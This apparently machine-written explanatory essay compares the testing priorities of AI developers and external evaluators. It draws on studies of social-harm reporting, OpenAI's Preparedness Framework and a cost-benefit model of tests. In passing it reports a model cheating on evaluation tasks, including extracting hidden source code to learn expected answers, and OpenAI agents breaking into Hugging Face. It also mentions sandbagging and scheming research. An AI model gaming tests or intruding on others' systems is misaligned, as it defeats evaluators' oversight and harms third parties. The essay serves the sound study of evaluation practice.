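# Aligning the testing priorities of external evaluators and AI developers

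## Who tests AI models, and what each tester needs to know

Testing an AI model means giving it questions or tasks under known conditions and recording what it does, to inform a decision about it. The company or group that trains a model, its developer, runs first-party tests on its own models. Testers outside the developer are called external evaluators, or third parties. They include government institutes, nonprofits, contractors, academics and civil society groups, and some of them examine a developer's safety practices as well as its models.

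A new model may be able to help with hacking, biology, fraud and much else, while a tester has a few days or weeks, a small staff and whatever access the developer grants. Nobody can test for everything, so each party ranks the risks, and the rankings often differ. This is partly because the parties have different information. For example, the developer may have seen the model misbehave during training when the outside tester has not. They also have different interests. A company with a launch date and an institute that advises ministers can agree on every fact about a model and still want to run different tests. Shared testing can supply missing information, but it can do little about differing interests.

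### The testers and their decisions

A developer's pressing decision is whether to release a model, and with what protections. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests and fixes leading up to that decision. Tests that could hold up a release naturally come first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, sets capability levels called High and Critical in areas such as biology and hacking, and a first-party team has to know whether a new model has reached one. Product teams are more immediately concerned with what to fix. Victoria Westerhoff, head of Microsoft's internal red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), told a 2024 workshop that understanding a product well helps a tester understand its potential harms, according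 to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. External evaluators usually start without that understanding.

A paid contractor's work also mostly informs the developer's decisions, because the developer is the customer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to help debug them; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the consulting firm Accenture will bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI to its tests of Anthropic's models. Payment does not clearly distinguish contractors from other testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers compensation to all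 its outside assessors, never contingent on the results, and that some decline it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that takes no payment for testing models, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that it accepts access and free model use from developers. Nonprofit evaluators don't release models of their own. They write for officials, journalists and members of the public who want to know how dangerous the models are. They can also specialise. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, while METR works mostly on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

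Governments need to prepare for advances in AI and, in some cases, to write rules about them. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* how it chose what to test. It tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, for effects on society, for autonomous action and for the strength of safeguards. It looked for areas where the potential harm was greatest, where government has its own expertise, such as national security, and where its work would not duplicate efforts elsewhere. An evaluator that avoids duplication will have a different list of tests from the developer's even if the two agree about which risks are worst, so different lists are weak evidence of disagreement.

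Academics may test a model only to decide whether a hypothesis is right. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and classed 57% as benchmarking, which compares systems on a standard set of tasks, and 10% as the safety-focused testing that people in the field call "evals". They warn that their selection may over-represent benchmarks. They also noticed that developers and regulators use the term "capability evaluation" for testing whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses use it for testing whether a system can automate a job.

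Civil society groups often want to compare companies, and some do so without testing any models themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers in a public index, sends them questionnaires. Its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records OpenAI's answer about which outsiders test its models. Such a group's first questions depend on what every company can answer. Other groups push for independent testing. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

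### From a question to a published report

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of a single evaluation because METR (2026) was unusually frank about the difficulties it had with the test.

METR was concerned about catastrophic loss of control over AI systems. It mainly tested what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do, because it thought capability was the more important limit on that risk for current models. OpenAI needed to know whether the model had reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in its framework. One set of software tasks could serve both purposes, but testing priorities will not always overlap in this way. The AI Security Institute draws up risk models, which trace how a capability could lead to real harm, and the detailed ones often require highly sensitive information about threat actors. A developer that has not seen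 these risk models has little reason to give the risks the same priority as the institute does.

Testers then need tasks to give the model. METR already had a suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Testers put a model that can run programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can act without reaching real systems. The AI Security Institute prepares its tasks, scoring rules and a draft of its report before it receives a model, because it has little time afterwards. Developers and evaluators can disagree about whether the developer should see the tasks. A developer would like to see them so that it can reproduce and fix a failure. The evaluator would often rather keep them private, because a test loses its value once a model has trained on it. For this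 reason, the institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries.

Then the evaluator has to obtain the model. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and an outsider may receive an early one while the developer is still changing the product. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, along with a version labelled "railfree" (presumably without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. The AI Security Institute asks for more, including the ability to train the model further. Time is even scarcer. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026)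 reports that the AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it worked.

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold (OpenAI calls it the harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation can have a large effect. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, cited in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because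 many users will have it. METR runs models from several developers through the same few scaffolds so that readers can compare the scores. Both approaches are sensible, but they can produce different scores for the same model. Interests can also conflict, because a poorly elicited model looks safer than it is, which helps anyone who wants to release it quickly. OpenAI's playbook does, however, count avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

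METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. An evaluator worried about hacking could reasonably count breaking a test as a capability, while a developer who wants to know whether the model can do an engineer's job could just as reasonably ignore it.

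METR treated none of the three figures as robust, but it still concluded that the model had not reached the Critical level. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent conclusion rested partly on the developer's own numbers. METR was also somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, reasoning that a company able to catch cheating would probably catch worse. It added that a better-behaved successor might worry it more, since that model could simply have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Others may interpret this evidence differently, and interpretation is contentious across the field. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the AI Security Institute complained in 2025 that researchers often exaggerate the results of tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

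The last step is publishing the results. Developers usually summarise outside tests in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards, sometimes with few details of method. METR published its own account, but only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved it. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight. Publication became an open dispute in the autumn of 2026, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic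 replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

### Several activities under one name

External evaluation includes more than running a model through tasks. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. OpenAI also sought outside review for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. A malicious user might retrain it for harm, but few outsiders have the equipment to test this at full scale, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. OpenAI also has specialists, such as biologists, try a model on their own scenarios and score how much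 it would help a novice.

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the nonprofit Redwood Research, offered the most useful sorting of these activities in a 2026 post. His main line runs between generating facts and analysing evidence. He suspects that the two need different skills, and that outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. He then asks whether a report's conclusions depend on facts it leaves out, which he calls "evidence-laundering" without meaning it as an insult. The missing facts may be the company's secrets or the evaluator's. Some of his classifications:

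| Work | What it does | Relies on company secrets | Relies on evaluator's secrets | Comparison between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests (METR, AI Security Institute) | Generates facts | No | Yes | Easy |
| Attempts to break into a developer's systems | Generates facts | Yes | No | Hard |
| US government test of the Chinese model DeepSeek | Generates facts | No | No | Easy |
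| METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report | Analyses evidence | Yes | No | Hard |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Analyses evidence | No | No | Easy |

Real projects don't fit neatly into these categories. For example, METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report described a dangerous-capability test but relied on scores and incident reports that OpenAI had shared privately.

Two of Shlegeris's other distinctions affect what a tester looks at first. The first is between present risk and a developer's readiness for later risk. He argues that present risks will probably look trivial until shortly before they become severe, and that any judgement of readiness depends on contentious assumptions about the future. Present risk is more relevant to a release decision, while a government that needs years to prepare has more reason to ask about readiness. The second is between marking developers down for what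 they don't disclose and giving them the benefit of the doubt. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, initially marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the grades less credible as a result. Giving the benefit of the doubt would have avoided that reaction but would also have rewarded any company with something to hide.

### From informal pilots to on-site work

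Outside testing before release began on a small scale. When METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release, it did not have the final version and could not train the model further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of such early work as informal pilots. Britain started building its institute in November 2023, and within about a year the institute had run several pre-release tests and begun joint testing with its American counterpart. These tests were voluntary for developers, as most still are. In 2025 OpenAI gave both institutes early checkpoints of its o3 model, and from GPT-5 onwards it let some evaluators read the model's reasoning. The larger change came after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating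 the break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture in September, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. In November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, on terms that Mother Jones criticised for giving OpenAI too much say over what they could see.

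## What developers and external evaluators test: the evidence

Nobody outside a developer knows everything it tests, so comparisons of testing priorities rely on what each party publishes or says it will do. One large study has scored the published reports on social harms, such as bias and pollution. There is less evidence on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and it consists mainly of policies and stated agendas.

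### Social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers published alongside 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. It also covers 248 sources of evaluations that appeared after release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from the model's own developer. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models. The paper also draws on interviews with ten people who build, evaluate or govern models.

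The study covers seven topics. Three concern what a model produces: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, and unequal performance, as when a model works better in one language than another. The fourth is privacy, which includes the risk that a model will reveal personal information it has memorised. The other three concern making and running a model: environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

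A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. On the two cost topics, technical details such as the type of chip or the running time were enough for a 1.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. A regression that allowed for differences between providers, countries and years gave log-odds ratios from -2.22 for financial cost to -4.66 for unequal performance. This means the odds that a first-party report reached any given score were about 9 times lower than a third-party report's on financial cost, and about 100 times lower on unequal performance. The main text says the difference holds for all seven topics, but the appendix supports only six. The estimate for labour was close to zero and very uncertain, because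 the dataset contains no third-party scores for that topic.

| Topic | Release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party scores in the dataset | Log-odds ratio for first-party reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 | -3.93 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 | -2.22 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 | -2.92 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 | -4.66 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 | -3.64 |
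| Privacy | 17% | 162 | -4.55 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 | -0.03 |

Developers and third parties agree more than one would expect from the averages. Both gave the most attention to sensitive content and the least to labour. They differ on the topics in between. Third parties studied bias and unequal performance much more than either kind of cost. Developers mentioned costs more often than bias, although many of those mentions may consist only of a chip's name.

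Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation labour. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because they lack information that developers could publish. Anyone with access to a model can prompt it to look for stereotypes, but no prompt will reveal what the developer's contractors paid the people who labelled its data. Outsiders have the same problem with environmental impact, since they need to know how much computing power the developer used and where its data centres are.

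Developers now also report less on some topics. Meta published strong evaluations of bias with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague mentions with the most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Environmental reporting fell sharply, with release reports averaging between 1.4 and 2.3 in the last three quarters of 2022 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. Some interviewees attributed the declines to commercial and political pressure.

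The decline on bias is less certain. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, the last in the study. Some quarters include very few models (the 1.5 comes from four), and the mix of developers changes each quarter. Comparisons within a single company, such as Meta, are therefore better evidence than the overall trend.

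### How much of the gap is real

Much of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from how the study scored topics that a document didn't cover, so the gap doesn't measure testing effort alone. The study scored every release report on all seven topics, so a developer that published a thorough bias test and nothing else would get one 3 and six 0s. A third-party paper on bias seems to have received a score for bias alone. The study doesn't state this, but if it had scored such papers on every topic, the dataset would contain hundreds of third-party 0s for labour, and it contains none.

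The study's tables allow a rough correction. Release reports scored 0 about two-thirds of the time. The remaining scores averaged about 1.7, which would halve the gap. Developers' later reports on their own models, which also seem to be scored only on the topics they cover, averaged about 2. So a developer that reports on a social harm at launch typically gives some results and little method, while an outsider usually gives both results and method. Omissions at launch still matter, because a customer choosing a model that day can't use results published a year later.

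The choice of sources also favoured third parties. For developers, the dataset includes whatever material came with the model. For third parties, it includes peer-reviewed papers found by searching for keywords on these topics, such as "fairness" and "carbon", along with leaderboards and some papers that team members knew about. Peer reviewers generally expect authors to describe their methods, and a good description of methods earns a 3. A developer's vague remark about bias would have entered the dataset with a 1, but a third party's would probably have been left out. The number of third-party scores on each topic also depends on the keywords used in the search, which included five for sensitive content and two for labour.

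Papers that tested many models also carried more weight. About 230 sources produced roughly 2,700 third-party scores, half of them on sensitive content. The regression doesn't account for several scores coming from the same paper, so its estimates may look more precise than they are.

The scoring seems reliable. Pairs of annotators independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85%, and the first-party coefficients stayed negative in an analysis that allowed for harsh and lenient annotators. The paper discloses that some of its authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the study, but the same procedure was applied to everything.

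However, the study measured reporting, which can be very different from testing. An interviewee at a for-profit company said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation" at places like OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the two companies' release reports averaged only 1.29 and 1.33 on that topic. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results a year and a half later. The study also did not assess the soundness of anyone's methods, so a badly designed test could get a high score of 3 if its designers described it well.

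The study is good evidence that developers publish less about social harms than outsiders do, especially at launch, but much weaker evidence that they test for those harms less. Developers' release reports also vary a lot. Google's averaged 1.30 across the seven topics, OpenAI's 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and xAI's 0.

Third-party testing also has gaps. Third parties mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular, and paid much less attention to others. An earlier study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that existing evaluations appeared to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of the public or regulators, and that the people affected by AI had little part in designing them. This may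 be less true now, because the interviews took place in early 2024, when government testing had barely started, but outside evaluators still don't necessarily design their tests for the public.

### Severe risks

Reuel and colleagues left out the reports that the AI Security Institute, METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, produced with developers, because those reports covered subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity. The study's averages therefore don't apply to severe risks. For those risks, developers and external evaluators often test in the same areas, particularly biology, hacking and loss of control. They disagree about which threats to look for in each area, when to test, and how thoroughly.

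OpenAI has published the criteria by which it chooses. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five conditions:

- plausible
- measurable
- severe
- net new, which means roughly that AI adds a danger that wasn't there before
- instantaneous or irremediable, which covers harms that strike at once and harms that nobody can undo

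Three areas qualify as tracked categories: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

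OpenAI classes five more areas as research categories because it thinks they could lead to severe harm but they don't yet meet the criteria. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI is still working out how these threats might unfold and how to test for them.

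Most of the social harms in the study by Reuel and colleagues would fail at least one of the five conditions. For example, discrimination in hiring is much older than AI, and carbon emissions build up slowly. OpenAI may still consider these harms important, since the framework is only meant to cover severe harm. But a team working from the framework would have no reason to prioritize them, while some academics have spent years studying little else.

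Persuasion is more contentious. OpenAI took it out of the framework in April 2025 and now handles it through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. The only technical reason he could find for dropping persuasion was the condition that harms be instantaneous or irremediable. He worried that OpenAI would put off dealing with risks that aren't yet dangerous enough until it was too late.

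I find the objection persuasive as far as testing is concerned.

None of the three replacements requires anyone to measure how persuasive a new model is before release. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, lists effects on society among the things it tests.

The April 2025 version of the framework still seems to be current, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still judged its new model, Astra, by the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Some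 accounts of the framework are out of date. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still included persuasion among the framework's categories.

External evaluators and OpenAI can test for different things under the same heading. METR's main concern is loss of control, and the AI Security Institute tests autonomous action. OpenAI's closest tracked category is AI self-improvement, while autonomy and replication are only research categories. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the software tasks it used happened to be useful for assessing both loss of control and self-improvement. But a model might be able to copy itself to another server without being very good at AI research, and a team working through the tracked categories would have less reason to check for that ability.

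For hacking, similarly, OpenAI describes a model at the Critical level as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A government institute with secret information about a criminal group could reasonably worry about a much weaker model that would help the group attack a poorly protected hospital. OpenAI's High level might cover such a model, but the company wouldn't know to test whether it would help that group unless the institute told it.

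The timing of tests matters more for some risks than for others. In August 2026 OpenAI's own preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security reported that the company would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking abilities before deploying it. Tests at that stage can still inform the decision to release a model to the public, but they may be too late for loss of control, because a model can do damage while the developer is still training or testing it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been released. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, welcomed the prominence it gave to misaligned models in internal use but called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. An evaluator worried about loss of control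 would want to start testing well before a model is close to release.

Developers and external evaluators also divide their effort differently. OpenAI says it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that it can repeat quickly, supplemented by slower investigations led by experts. An external evaluator typically sees far fewer versions and can examine each one more closely. For instance, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on working out which of the model's successes came from cheating. Neither approach is clearly better, because frequent automated tests are more likely to catch a sudden change between versions, while a close look at one version is more likely to show that a score is misleading.

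Shared headings may also make the two sides seem to agree more than they do. Developers decide who gets early access, and an evaluator is more likely to get it by offering a test the developer already wants. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access. Evaluators with other priorities may therefore be missing from the comparison.

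### Who tests what

External evaluators differ in their priorities. METR and SecureBio, for example, each share more priorities with OpenAI than with each other. The table compares OpenAI's priorities with those of several external evaluators. OpenAI's figures for social harms are its average scores for release reports in the study by Reuel and colleagues. The last column gives the number of third-party scores in the same study, which did not cover severe risks. A dash means that a risk is not one of the evaluator's main stated priorities, although the evaluator may still do some work on it.

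| Risk | OpenAI | AI Security Institute | METR | SecureBio | Papers and leaderboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tracked category | Tests | - | Tests biology | Not covered |
| Hacking | Tracked category | Tests | - | - | Not covered |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked category | - | Tests | - | Not covered |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Research categories | Tests autonomous action | Main concern | - | Not covered |
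| Persuasion and wider effects on society | Persuasion handled outside the framework | Tests effects on society | - | - | Not covered |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | - | - | - | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | - | - | - | 465 |
| Unequal performance | 1.18 | - | - | - | 386 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | - | - | - | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 0.29 | - | - | - | 154 |
| Financial cost | 0.24 | - | - | - | 164 |
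| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | - | - | - | 0 |

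## Why the priorities differ

A simple formula shows how information and interests each affect a party's testing priorities:

value of a test = chance of a fault × chance that the test finds it × loss to the party

The first two terms are questions of fact, so the two sides should disagree less about them as they share evidence. The third depends on who would suffer, and evidence about the model does little to change that. The formula leaves out release deadlines and fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, which also affect what people test.

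### An invented example

Suppose that a developer and the public are each ranking three tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Fault | Chance of the fault | Chance the test finds it | Loss to developer | Loss to public | Value to developer | Value to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing product failure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Bias in hiring | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
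| Help with a pathogen | 0.05 | 0.4 | 50 | 500 | 1.0 | 10 |

The developer would start with the product failure and the public with the pathogen, even though they agree about every probability.

Now suppose the developer has internal evidence that cuts the chance of the pathogen fault to 0.005. If it keeps the evidence to itself, it puts the pathogen test last, at 0.1, while the public still puts it first, at 10. If it shares the evidence, the public's value falls to 1.0 and both sides put the pathogen test last, but they still disagree about which test to run first. The developer still wants to start with the product failure, and the public now wants to start with bias in hiring.

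Different interests don't always lead to different priorities. If more evidence lowered the estimated chance of a product failure to 0.05, evaluators and developers would both rank bias testing first. However, the public has to believe the evidence, and a developer that wants to skip a test benefits from a low estimate whether or not it is accurate.

### Who bears the loss

A developer can lose customers when its product fails, while biased hiring mostly hurts job applicants, who may never have chosen to use the product. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that this difference affects what companies test. A model designer at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The designer also said that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it because of the political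 climate. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic content because they already treat it as a corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less likely to damage their reputations.

These interviews are reasonable evidence that such motives exist, because employees have little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own companies. But the interviews can't show how common the motives are. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the university researcher was describing companies from outside. The team found interviewees through its own professional contacts, and under the interview guide, interviewers were to show them charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. One author chose the quotations.

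*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found something similar in interviews with 35 people at IBM who build AI agents for users. Each person ranked five risks, chosen at random from those they had rated as relevant to their product, and explained the order. Fourteen talked about how well the agent did its task, 13 about whether people would use it, 12 about failures after launch and 11 about complying with regulations. They gave less thought to wider harms such as job losses. One participant put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust, because that risk was much further along the road map.

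Responsibility was also divided within the company. Fifteen of the 35 participants described risks as belonging partly to someone else, often because another team had built the component. The person ranking the risks may therefore bear even less of the loss than the company does. The study is limited as evidence about testing because it covers one company, its participants build products that use models, and much of their discussion was about fixing risks rather than looking for them.

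Developers test for severe risks as well as embarrassing faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers assess these risks before release and sometimes add protections without proof that they are needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous knowledge of weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. A company has good reasons to avoid contributing to a catastrophe, which is why the pathogen fault carries the developer's largest loss in the example. But that loss is only a tenth of the public's, and it may seem smaller still to a manager thinking about this year's results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

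### What each side knows

Developers have training records, user data and the results of their own attacks on their models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns because they hold this information.

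Outsiders who can't see internal evidence have to guess how likely a fault is. For a catastrophic risk, even a small overestimate can push a test to the top of the list, as it did with the pathogen. Limited access also affects which tests are worth attempting. An evaluator who can only send a model questions will prefer to test for faults that show up in its answers, even if faults that only further training can reveal would be worse.

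Developers have gaps in their knowledge too. They lack the secret intelligence that governments hold, and they can also lack expertise in new technology such as agents. Nine of the 35 IBM participants in a study by Lee and colleagues said agents were too new for the company to have established guidance or expertise, so they relied on their own judgement about which harms mattered.

Some risks get little attention from either developers or external evaluators. *Brainrot* (2026) examined the priorities of industry and technical researchers, including publications at AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Hacking and weapons of mass destruction had received more attention over the last two years, while addiction to AI systems and the loss of skills from relying on them remained neglected. Publication counts don't measure how serious these harms are. But if a developer and an evaluator have both ignored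 a harm, they won't discover it by comparing their existing evidence.

### Which risks have usable tests

Some faults are much easier to test for than others. An interviewee at a startup told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets more attention partly because people know how to measure it, whereas the other social harms are "fairly nebulous". This may explain why developers and third parties both study it more than anything else on the list, since they can use the same tests despite their different interests.

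*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmark questions with the categories of risk under the EU's AI Act and found few on severe risks. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research and development. Hacking had 31 questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities had 17, while 9,502 tested whether a model could handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. A developer that relied on public benchmarks would therefore learn almost nothing about loss of control. METR, the AI Security Institute and large developers build their own private tests, which the count does not include.

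Building a good test is expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that a question is most useful when it is close to the limit of what current models can do. An easy question no longer separates good models from better ones. As models improve, fewer experts can write questions that are hard enough, so useful questions become more expensive.

They also give a formal reason to expect too few good tests. Suppose that spending I on a test gives it validity B, which is worth V(B) to society. Society does best by spending until the last pound produces a pound's worth of benefit. But a private producer captures only a fraction α of the benefit, where α is less than 1, so it maximises

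αV(B) − C(I)

where C(I) is the cost of the investment. It therefore stops spending too early. If α is 0.2, for example, the producer stops once another pound of spending would bring society less than five pounds of benefit. The argument is sound under the paper's assumptions, but it doesn't estimate α for any real organisation. A government institute or a charity may also spend money on tests without expecting to capture any of the benefit.

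Developers can also use the difficulty of measurement as an excuse for not reporting. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and labour partly to a lack of reliable methods, but they reject that explanation for the decline in environmental reporting because developers had published such figures in earlier years. Measurement is still difficult, however. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are.

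### Deadlines and exposure

Deadlines favour quick tests. Suppose that, in the original version of the example, the product test takes one day, the bias test three and the pathogen test ten. With ten days available, the developer would run the first two tests, worth a total of 3.4 to it, while the public would spend all ten days on the pathogen test. With only five days, neither side could complete the pathogen test, so both would choose the product and bias tests. The two sides can therefore appear to agree when an evaluation is very short. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, so the tests it ran may be weak evidence of which ones it would have chosen with more time.

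A late result is also less useful to a developer than to many outsiders. A company can't use a finding that arrives in March to decide on a release in January, but an official can still use it to draft rules for the next generation of models. At IBM, nine of the 35 participants said that time pressure had led them to put off reducing risks, and ten said that this work competed with other business priorities.

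Fear of bad publicity or legal trouble can encourage testing but discourage publication. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that regulation and a desire to reduce risk lead companies to run evaluations, because the results help them decide how much risk to accept. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. An outsider wouldn't know which tests the developer had already run and might spend weeks repeating them.

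A developer may sometimes prefer not to know about a problem. Suppose that finding bias in hiring would save the developer its loss of 2 but create a written record that added 3 to its expected legal costs. The test's value to the developer would be 0.4 × 0.5 × (2 − 3), or −0.2, so the developer would be better off without the test even if it were free. The interviews suggest that law matters to companies, though they don't show that any company has made this calculation. A law that punished a failure to test would give developers a reason to run the test.

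### What evaluators want

No real evaluator stands to lose exactly what the public does. Evaluators need money and access to models, and they usually want people to read their reports. Each of these can change what they test.

Kalkar and colleagues observe that most external evaluations happen because a company has agreed to or paid for them. The company therefore controls the terms, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid tests the company would find threatening. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that, without clear terms agreed in advance, a developer could also restrict access partway through a review or stop evaluators from following up worrying findings. Researchers who test models without an invitation may lose their access or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, so they also have reasons to avoid certain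 subjects.

It's hard to tell how often evaluators give in to this pressure, because there's no record of the tests they never proposed. But METR published its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, so dependence on access doesn't always keep evaluators quiet.

Money creates similar problems. An auditor who owns shares in a company, for example, could lose money by finding a serious fault there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts own shares in AI companies, and advises that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company under review. It also recommends moving away from arrangements in which auditors depend directly on the companies they examine.

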